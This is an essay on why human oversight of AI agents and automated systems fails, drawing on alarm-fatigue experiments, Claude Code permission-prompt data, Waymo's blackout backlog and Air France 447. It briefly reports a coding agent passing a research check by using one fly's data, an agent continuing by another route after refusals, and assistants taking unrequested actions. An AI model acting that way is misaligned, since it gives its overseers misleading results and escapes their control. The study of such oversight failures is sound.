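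Passi and Singh do have new data, though on a different question. They observed a team in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used data from a single fly. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer.

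Another possible error was even harder to see. An agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. To check quickly for problems earlier in the analysis, the lead researcher plotted the left and right front legs to see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. But the legs can still alternate on the graph when the labels are one frame off.

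These biologists examined finished work and could take their time, which is easier than taking over a running system in a crisis. Even so, the volume of records can be a problem. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes half an hour, as long as Bainbridge's most careful operators spent getting a feel for their plant.

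Passi and Singh also say that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Their fieldwork did not test this or measure whether anybody lost skill. It does show that, to catch the errors, the team had to know how a fly walks and why a biologist averages each fly separately. People usually learn such things by doing the analysis themselves. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about the automated plants of her day, which were monitored by former manual operators. The plants were "riding on their skills", and nobody could expect the next generation to have those skills.

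## Why do people stop reading warnings and approval requests?

Even an overseer who has kept all their skills can't help if they don't read the alert. Tiredness is one reason people stop reading, but false alarms may matter as much. Dangerous actions are rare, so most warnings about them are false, and people learn from experience to expect a false alarm.

### A good detector can raise mostly false alarms

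Suppose a group of AI agents takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day it raises

10 × 0.99 + 9,990 × 0.01 = 9.9 + 99.9 ≈ 110 alerts

About 10 of these alerts are real, so ten out of every eleven are false, even though the detector classifies 99% of all actions correctly.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call the share of alarms that are real their positive predictive value. It depends on the detector and also on the base rate, which is how common the dangerous events are. If b is the base rate, h the share of dangerous events that the detector catches and f the share of harmless events that it flags, then

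predictive value = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

In the example, 9.0% of alerts are real. A detector that caught every dangerous action would raise that share only to 9.1%, because most alerts come from harmless actions. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 1%.

As agents get safer, each alert is less likely to be real. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the same detector still raises about 101 alerts a day, only one of which is real.

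Existing alarm systems have the same problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites figures from the company Vectra AI, according to which network security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67% of them and report that 83% are false. The paper also cites hospital research in which between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid. In process plants, a single fault can also set off a flood of alarms.

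Conklin and colleagues propose a new way to handle security alerts on submarines, where some alerts need repairs that the crew cannot make at sea and others never clear. They consider it rational for a sailor to conclude that a display full of these alerts is mostly noise, but that conclusion becomes catastrophic when the display shows a real intrusion.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Checking 110 alerts at five minutes each takes more than nine hours. An overseer who takes every alert seriously has no time for other work and probably can't get through them all.

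Now suppose that checking is impossible, so the overseer must either pause the agents or let them carry on. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, M the harm from missing a real one and F the cost of a needless pause. Pausing on every alert is worthwhile if

pM > (1 − p)F

With p at 9%, M has to be more than about ten times F. A runaway loop easily meets that condition, but plenty of ordinary mistakes don't. The overseer's incentives may also differ from the organisation's, because ten times out of eleven the overseer is annoyed by a needless pause, while the harm from the rare disaster may fall on somebody else.

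Manzey and colleagues studied this choice in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while deciding whether to rework containers that an alarm system had flagged as faulty. They could not check whether an alarm was right. Every group's alarm system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. Only the base rate of faulty containers differed between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real.

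The students first practised with feedback and then learned the exact figures for their group. By the second half of the experiment, students in the group where 10% of alarms were real responded to about 16% of them, while those in the 70% and 90% groups responded to nearly all. In the three groups where half of the alarms or fewer were real, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of their alarms. This is the "cry-wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them.

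For most of those 16, ignoring the alarms was also the best way to earn points. The scoring penalised a missed fault and a needless rework equally, so when most alarms were false, a student did best by ignoring them all. This also left more time for the arithmetic.

Another 16 of the 35 responded to some alarms and ignored others, although they had no way to tell which were real. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found this more often in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 students a demanding task and a set of alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real.

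Responding to alarms only as often as they are real is a poor compromise. If a quarter of the alarms are real and a person responds to a random quarter, they make the right choice 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if they ignored every alarm. They also miss three quarters of the real ones. Staff at Knight Capital and Citigroup passed over warnings before costly trading errors, but these experiments don't show that they had good reason to.

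### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The base rate of real danger is usually even lower for approval requests than for alarms, because an alarm sounds when something looks wrong, while software that needs permission for a type of action asks every time. If the agents in the example asked about all 10,000 actions, one request in 1,000 would be for a dangerous action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of how people handle such requests. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks the user before it runs many commands. In auto mode, an AI model reviews the commands instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

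Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Both blocked 137 commands and both allowed the remaining 110.

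| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command that passed the check had then gone to one of these testers, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers caught about one in twenty of the commands that reached them.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Still, the drop is large and consistent with alert fatigue.

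Fatigue within a session cannot explain most of the misses, though, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", and some may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Others may have read the command without seeing why it was dangerous. The study does not separate these explanations, and they need different remedies. Rest, for example, helps a tired reviewer but not one who doesn't understand the command.

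There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human oversight. Anthropic was testing its own product and cited the results as a reason for making it the default for many customers. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

On the last point, an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the version it describes wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, so the check let nearly all of them through. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended reviewing them manually.

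Most importantly, the study tested only single commands. It did not test whether people or the automated check could notice several agents driving each other into a loop, where every command might look harmless. People who missed a clearly dangerous command seem unlikely to do better at noticing such a loop.

### People approve commands but argue with plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in actual use. An earlier post put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because if 999 in 1,000 requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

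More tellingly, the same product's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A user may reject a safe plan simply because they want something else, but people can hardly reject so many plans without reading at least some of them. Plans come up less often than commands, describe a whole course of action in ordinary language, and give the user something to have an opinion about.

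Many users choose not to see the prompts at all. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often called "YOLO mode" after "you only live once". In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code is in that file. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes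 damage.

An approval also reveals little about why somebody gave it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and need not mean that trust has grown. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent carried on with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the boundary. People have little reason to read a request carefully if refusing it seems to change nothing.

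*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

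This looks like habituation, and Yu and colleagues lean towards that reading, but they had no direct measure of code quality. If the agents' code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The drop in comments does little to rule this out, because reviewers usually have less to complain about when they approve a change. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because of a longer backlog. Even the most experienced reviewers declined to approve more than half of the changes, so code review remained a far more serious check than a permission prompt that people approve 97% of the time.

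### More oversight can let more danger through

If people grow less careful as requests pile up, each unnecessary request makes the next one less likely to get a proper reading. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simple model of this. A reviewer's reliability r, the chance that they stop a dangerous action sent to them, depends on the number of reviews ℓ that they have already done:

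r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of reviews they can do before they start to miss dangerous actions. Each review beyond C lowers the share they catch by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20% at 40 reviews beyond C. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

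Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model gave the ambiguous ones a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran unchecked. With a lower threshold, fewer dangerous actions run unchecked, but the reviewer has more to review and tires sooner.

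| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating every action is worse than escalating only some. The danger levels are high partly because about two thirds of the actions in the test set should not have run without approval.

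Suppose that the reviewer in the earlier example of 10,000 actions has a capacity of 25 and starts fresh each day, and that the dangerous actions arrive at random. If all 10,000 actions need approval, the reviewer's reliability is at its 20% floor for nearly the whole day, and the reviewer catches about 2 of the 10 dangerous ones. If only the detector's 110 alerts go to the reviewer, average reliability is about 52%, and the reviewer catches about 5.

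A less sensitive detector might catch only 90% of the dangerous actions but wrongly flag just 0.1% of the others. It would raise about 19 alerts, few enough for the reviewer to check properly, and the reviewer would catch all 9 of the real ones. The detector would miss one dangerous action instead of almost none, but the total that gets through would fall from 5 to 1. Limiting how many requests a reviewer gets can therefore stop more dangerous actions.

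But the result depends on the assumption that reliability falls with load. Turan says that the model assumes fatigue rather than measuring it, and that nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers. If a reviewer caught a constant 13.6% of dangerous actions whatever the load, escalating everything would be the safest policy, though slow and expensive. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports the assumption that reliability falls, but not the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Even the early testers did slightly worse than the model's exhausted reviewer.

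The model also needs a fixed list of dangerous actions, but which actions count as dangerous is partly a matter of opinion. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 safe as a pragmatic one. People probably also differ over which alerts are false, and the more pragmatic ones may stop reading sooner.

### Air traffic controllers kept responding

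People do not always tune out false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities. These alerts warn controllers when two aircraft may come too close together. The study used the records to check whether each alert was true, and whether and when an aircraft changed its path in response.

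Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no sign that controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded more slowly to true ones or left more of them unanswered, as would be expected if they had been tuning alerts out. They also found no increase in aircraft coming too close together. With only five facilities to compare, they could have missed a modest effect, but their evidence comes from professionals doing their real job.

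Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for en-route traffic and 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low were nuisances. They warned that nuisance alerts distract controllers and can desensitise them. However, their estimate relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the nuisance count could include alerts that controllers wrongly ignored. It therefore provides little evidence about whether controllers had become desensitised.

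The controllers often responded before the alert. They were already following the aircraft and had seen the conflict coming, so the alert mostly confirmed what they knew. They had what Bainbridge, writing about plant operators, described as an up-to-date picture of the process in their heads. An overseer who hears from the agents only when an alarm sounds has no such picture to check the alarm against.

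The controllers' alerts were also much more believable than those in the 10,000-action example, since 53% were true. But in the student experiment without a way to check alarms, people still ignored many of them when half were real, so the share of true alerts is probably not the whole explanation.

### A quick way to check makes a large difference

Manzey and colleagues tested another explanation. In their second experiment, 80 new students did the same work but could also check whether a container really was faulty. The check was always right, but it took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their arithmetic.

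The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, the students checked most of them. Many students had ignored more than 90% of the alarms before, but nobody did this time. The group with 90% false alarms made the right decision on 98% of its alarms. But checking alarms reduced the students' work on the other task. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

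In a third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and people still checked nearly as often. A heavier workload reduced checking more. When another 60 students had a third task to do at the same time, the twelve who had a 10% rate of real alarms again ignored most alarms, and three of them ignored more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were real, checking was still the most common response.

People seem to keep responding to unreliable alarms if they can easily check whether each one is real and are not too busy to do so. A controller with a radar screen can often check easily, but a user who sees only an opaque command has to open the file and read the code. Prompts that showed what an action will do and whether the user can undo it would help. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the action can be undone.

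*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some support for clear prompts. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

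They also treated the actions differently, so they were evidently reading the prompts. Most approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight (88%), but few let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling (21%). But the conditions were easy, because the day had only 18 prompts, with a base rate of 39%, and deciding on them took less than two and a half minutes in total. Nobody had time to get used to hundreds of harmless requests. An unrequested airport call is also much less serious than a destructive command.

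Yan also found that fewer prompts did not automatically make people more careful. A second group set rules beforehand to allow, forbid or ask about whole categories of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and saw about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the group that reviewed each action individually. Yet when asked to approve an action they hadn't requested, they did so 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Part of the gap may be due to selection, because people who had forbidden a category never saw prompts about it.

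Even a good check may take too long for a fast group of agents. The students needed eight seconds to check a single alarm, even though they could get a perfect answer in a few clicks. In that time, the damage in the one-second loop would grow 6.7-fold.

When people cannot check an alarm, Manzey and colleagues suggest having a machine respond if most of the alarms are real, because people would respond to nearly all of them anyway. If most are false but a miss would be disastrous, they suggest that the organisation order people to respond every time instead of leaving it to their judgment. This is the usual rule for the collision-avoidance alarm in an airliner.

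Responding to every alert is affordable if each response is cheap. Suppose that a short pause costs $100, and that a dangerous action costs $100,000 unless a pause stops it. Pausing on all 110 alerts each day wastes about $10,000 on false alarms and prevents about $990,000 of damage. Software can trigger the pause as soon as an alert goes off, because nobody has to work out first which ten alerts are real.

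## What happens when many agents ask for help at once?

Pausing an agent does little harm if someone soon lets it carry on. But if a person has to look at each paused agent first, the agents queue up. A steady stream of requests tires people over hours, while a sudden burst can overwhelm even a fresh team that is reading everything carefully.

### Why requests come in bursts

Suppose that 1,000 agents each ask for help once an hour on average, and that 20 people answer them, taking 30 seconds per request. About 17 requests arrive each minute, and the team can answer 40. If the agents ran into difficulty independently, more than 40 requests would arrive in a minute only about once in five years, and a manager might well conclude that the team is too large.

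That calculation treats the agents' troubles as independent, but they often share a cause. Agents built on the same model tend to be unsure about the same things. If they all rely on one price feed, they all get bad data when it breaks, and if they work in the same city or market, they face the same disruptions. One agent's trouble can also cause another's, because an agent that stops to wait may hold up others that depend on it. The average number of requests on ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to how many will arrive in a crisis.

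### How many agents can one person serve?

Research on supervising robots offers a rough answer called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed the idea in the early 2000s. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. Then

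fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots a person can attend to while one works alone, and adding 1 counts that robot itself. With a neglect time of 60 minutes and an interaction time of half a minute, one person can serve 121 agents, so the team of 20 could serve 2,420.

A crisis can easily shorten the time agents work alone and lengthen the time each question takes. If a shared disruption leaves each agent able to work for only 10 minutes before it needs help, fan-out drops to 21, and 1,000 agents need 48 people. If the questions are also unfamiliar and take a minute each, fan-out drops to 11, and the agents need 91 people.

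Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that each agent asks for help just as the person finishes with the previous one. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise drones, and her colleagues added waiting time to the formula. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Both kinds of waiting reduce how many drones one person can supervise.

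### Waits grow slowly, then suddenly

The table estimates how long requests wait for the team of 20, using the Erlang C formula from queueing theory, which call centres use to plan staffing. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary around an average, here 30 seconds.

| Requests per minute | Share of the team's capacity | Average wait before somebody answers |
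|---|---|---|
| 17 | 42% | Almost none |
| 36 | 90% | 8 seconds |
| 38 | 95% | 23 seconds |
| 39.6 | 99% | 2 minutes 22 seconds |
| 100 | 250% | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

A team can thus run at 90% of its capacity with hardly any delay, which makes it hard to tell from its past response times how close it is to the limit.

The last row shows the shared upset, in which each agent asks for help every 10 minutes. Each minute, 100 requests arrive and the team clears 40, so the queue grows by 60. After 10 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. If the upset then ends and demand returns to 17 requests a minute, the team needs another 26 minutes to clear the backlog.

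This assumes that agents keep working, and keep asking, while their earlier requests wait. If they stop instead, they send no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly and levels off with about 600 agents stopped and 400 working, even though everybody on the team is busy the whole time.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. That afternoon and evening, 829 of Waymo's driverless taxis spent time in the affected area.

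When a Waymo car is unsure, it sends a question to a remote assistant, whose advice the car's software can use or reject (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). The remote staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If the whole fleet were on the road and each answer took 30 seconds (a guess), then by the fan-out formula each car could ask one question about every 21 minutes.

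The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and the checks had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

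Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. The cars wait until somebody answers, so some stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or bring them back.

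Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the affected area. That is nearly two stops per car, though some later accounts mistook the figure for the number of cars. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The count includes stops for traffic jams and other ordinary reasons, so it overstates how often cars were stuck waiting for an assistant.

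The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, pointed out that the filing gives neither the number of requests nor the response times. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how many more assistants would have been enough or rule out other causes of the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks. A car without a connection gets no answer, however many assistants are on duty. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, but the backlog and the network failures may both have contributed.

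### A sensible rule for one car

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports that view. Asking for confirmation at a dark traffic light is a sensible rule for one car, and probably delays it by a few seconds. But hundreds of cars following the rule in the same blackout asked more questions than the assistants could answer promptly.

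Foster writes that an escalation policy has to weigh the burden of interrupting a person against the risk of letting an agent act alone. In a large group, one more question does more harm when many others are already waiting. An agent that considers only its own situation will therefore ask too often in a crisis, when every question delays the answers to all the others.

Waymo had time to respond. The surge came about five hours after the first traffic signals went dark, and Waymo suspended the service almost an hour later. No runaway loop at machine speed was involved. The company could have prepared during the afternoon if it had recognised that a spreading blackout would make its cars unsure at the same time.

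### The telephone line filled up too

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency filed it for itself and for the police, fire and emergency management departments. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes.

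Some of the stopped cars held up emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and the dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold ten minutes later. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. The same had happened on a smaller scale in June 2025, when five calls to the hotline got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

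The blackout overloaded two channels at once. The assistants were too busy to answer the cars promptly, and people who could see a car doing harm could not reach anyone able to move it. An organisation that relies on outsiders to report what its own monitoring misses can lose both the monitoring and the reports in the same crisis.

The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warned that its records are incomplete and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A backlog takes time to clear, and cars returning to a depot probably still had to cross dark intersections.

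The robotaxis also blocked each other, so some had to move before others could, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS. If five cars are stuck in a row and all ask for help, but the front car's request is last in the queue, answering the other four first frees none of them. Assistants who see each request separately can't tell which car has to move first.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

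Waymo told the Commission that a sudden rise in questions about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert. The company said it can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer questions.

Because the questions have a common cause, the second change lets one person's decision replace hundreds of separate answers. In the example with 100 requests a minute, it would have to eliminate 64 of them to bring the team down to 90% of its capacity. Achieving the same by adding people would take 36 more responders, who would have little to do on an ordinary day. However, a mistake in a common answer affects every agent at once.

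At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described a system for deciding which problems to handle first, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The company said it could now bring in more staff during major incidents. But KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative could not say how many people the company had added, so the supervisors could not judge whether the extra staff would be enough.

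The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that from July 1, companies must answer hotline calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. They must also report when a car is immobilised in a traffic lane, and whether several cars of the same make were immobilised at once. A stop counts as an immobilisation only if a person has to retrieve the car or drive it, so more than 96% of the December stops would not qualify. Even a few minutes' wait in the middle of an intersection can do a lot of harm.

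In August, California Public Utilities Commission staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026), after asking the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the December outage, but the staff ruled that safe operation on the road was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. The approval is therefore not a finding that the fleet would cope with another blackout.

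### Agents that are wrong together may not ask

A shared weakness does not always produce a surge of requests. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes five events on April 19, 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. A similar event had happened eight days earlier. The cars did not recognise the signs, so they presumably had no reason to ask for help. An alert based on the number of requests would not detect this kind of error, however many agents made it.

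San Francisco was also an easier case than a crisis among agents with different owners. Waymo owned all the cars, so it could suspend the whole service with one decision and update every car's software. The cars' goals didn't conflict, and much the same advice about dark signals suited all of them. If several companies' agents are trading with each other, each company sees only the requests from its own agents. Advice that helps one agent, such as to cut its price, may lead a rival's agent to ask for help next.

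The consequences of waiting also differ. A stopped car can block a street, but a bookseller's pricing program would end the price spiral by stopping. If the programs instead kept trading at one round a second, they would complete 900 rounds before anybody read the last request in the 15-minute queue.

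## What has aviation learned about sudden handovers to pilots?

A Waymo car can stop and wait for an answer when its software can't determine what to do, but an airliner has to keep flying. If its automation disconnects, the pilots must take over at several hundred miles an hour. Flight recorders store what the aircraft did and what the crew said, often to the second, so investigators can work out which step of a takeover failed. The record is biased, though, because investigators examine crashes much more closely than the many flights on which a crew took over without trouble.

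### "What is it doing now?"

In the 1990s, David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied how airline crews work with cockpit automation. Their 1998 paper, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator sessions, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. When pilots described incidents, they kept asking what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Woods and Sarter, with Charles Billings, had called these incidents automation surprises.

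Well before the crew are surprised, a gap opens between what they think the automation is set up to do and what it will actually do. Crews usually noticed this gap when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and rarely from the displays. By then they might have little time to recover, even if every component was working as designed.

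Woods and Sarter found that automation was most likely to surprise its users when it acted without an immediately preceding command, the users didn't fully understand how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

A common trigger is a mode error, in which a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Suppose a bookseller's pricing program has a discount mode and a fixed-price mode. The seller types 20, meaning 20% off a $500 book, but the program is in fixed-price mode and offers the book for $20. Cockpit automation has many modes and can switch between them by itself in response to flight conditions or an earlier input, so a pilot can be wrong about the mode without having changed it.

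Cockpit automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it, as Bainbridge noted about process plants. If ice on one wing makes an aircraft tend to roll, the autopilot keeps the wings level until it can't correct any further. The pilots then suddenly get an aircraft that is hard to control. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control.

They point out that a human co-pilot in the same position would mention that the aircraft was getting hard to hold level. Automation could likewise show that it is having difficulty controlling the aircraft or approaching its limits before it hands over. They suggest warnings that build up in stages, because an alarm at a fixed threshold often comes too late or too early, and a signal for every correction would be constant noise.

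Woods and Sarter also criticise designs in which either the machine or the person does the whole job. People then take over in the middle of a worsening situation and lose the machine's help at the same moment. They prefer designs that let people redirect the automation while it carries on with part of the work.

Their study describes patterns but does not estimate how often surprises happen. Most of the breakdowns in it had no serious consequences, because pilots' expertise usually made up for the automation's weaknesses.

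### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. Around 2 a.m., the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controls engine thrust. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, gives the sequence almost second by second.

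| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 | The other says they have "lost the speeds" |
| 31 | One speed display is correct again |
| 45 | The other co-pilot starts calling the captain |
| 46 | A stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 60 | All three speed displays agree again |
| About 97 | The captain returns |
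| 263 | The recordings end |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot at the controls mostly kept pulling it up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It then fell at around 10,000 feet a minute, and everyone on board died.

The original fault was fairly minor and lasted about a minute. According to the BEA, faults like this did not endanger a flight as long as the crew kept the speed, thrust and angle of the nose roughly where they were. Air France crews had reported nine similar incidents in the preceding year or so, and the airline later found six more in its flight data. Those crews had handled much the same handover without crashing.

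Flight 447 was also quite stable when the autopilot disconnected. It needed gentle corrections to keep its wings level, but would have held its altitude with almost no input. The co-pilot instead made large, abrupt inputs. The BEA attributes the first of these largely to surprise, and could not establish why he kept pulling the nose up. Like the distracted drivers who switched off the automation before checking the mirror, he had control before he understood the situation, but his first actions made it much worse.

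### Alarms that did not give the cause

The aircraft's computers had responded to conflicting speed readings of the kind that blocked probes produce. The messages on the crew's display listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and a change in how the flight controls worked, but not the cause. The other co-pilot read them out in a disorganised way, and the BEA thinks the messages probably gave the impression of many separate failures.

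One of the messages concerned a change in the mode of the controls. In their normal mode, the controls prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft, but after the speed readings failed, they switched to a mode without that protection. The other co-pilot mentioned the change, but the BEA suggests that the one at the controls may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall.

The alarms also interfered with each other. In the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, an alert about the aircraft's altitude sounded for 34 seconds. One of the pilots pressed a lit button next to the one that would have silenced it. The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and the warning stopped, even though the aircraft was still deep in a stall. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could make the readings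 valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the co-pilot then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped.

Nobody can tell how much this influenced him, but it is a serious flaw in any alarm that a person relies on to judge whether a remedy is working. An alarm for a runaway price could likewise go quiet just as the problem becomes extreme if its software discards prices above $1 million as errors.

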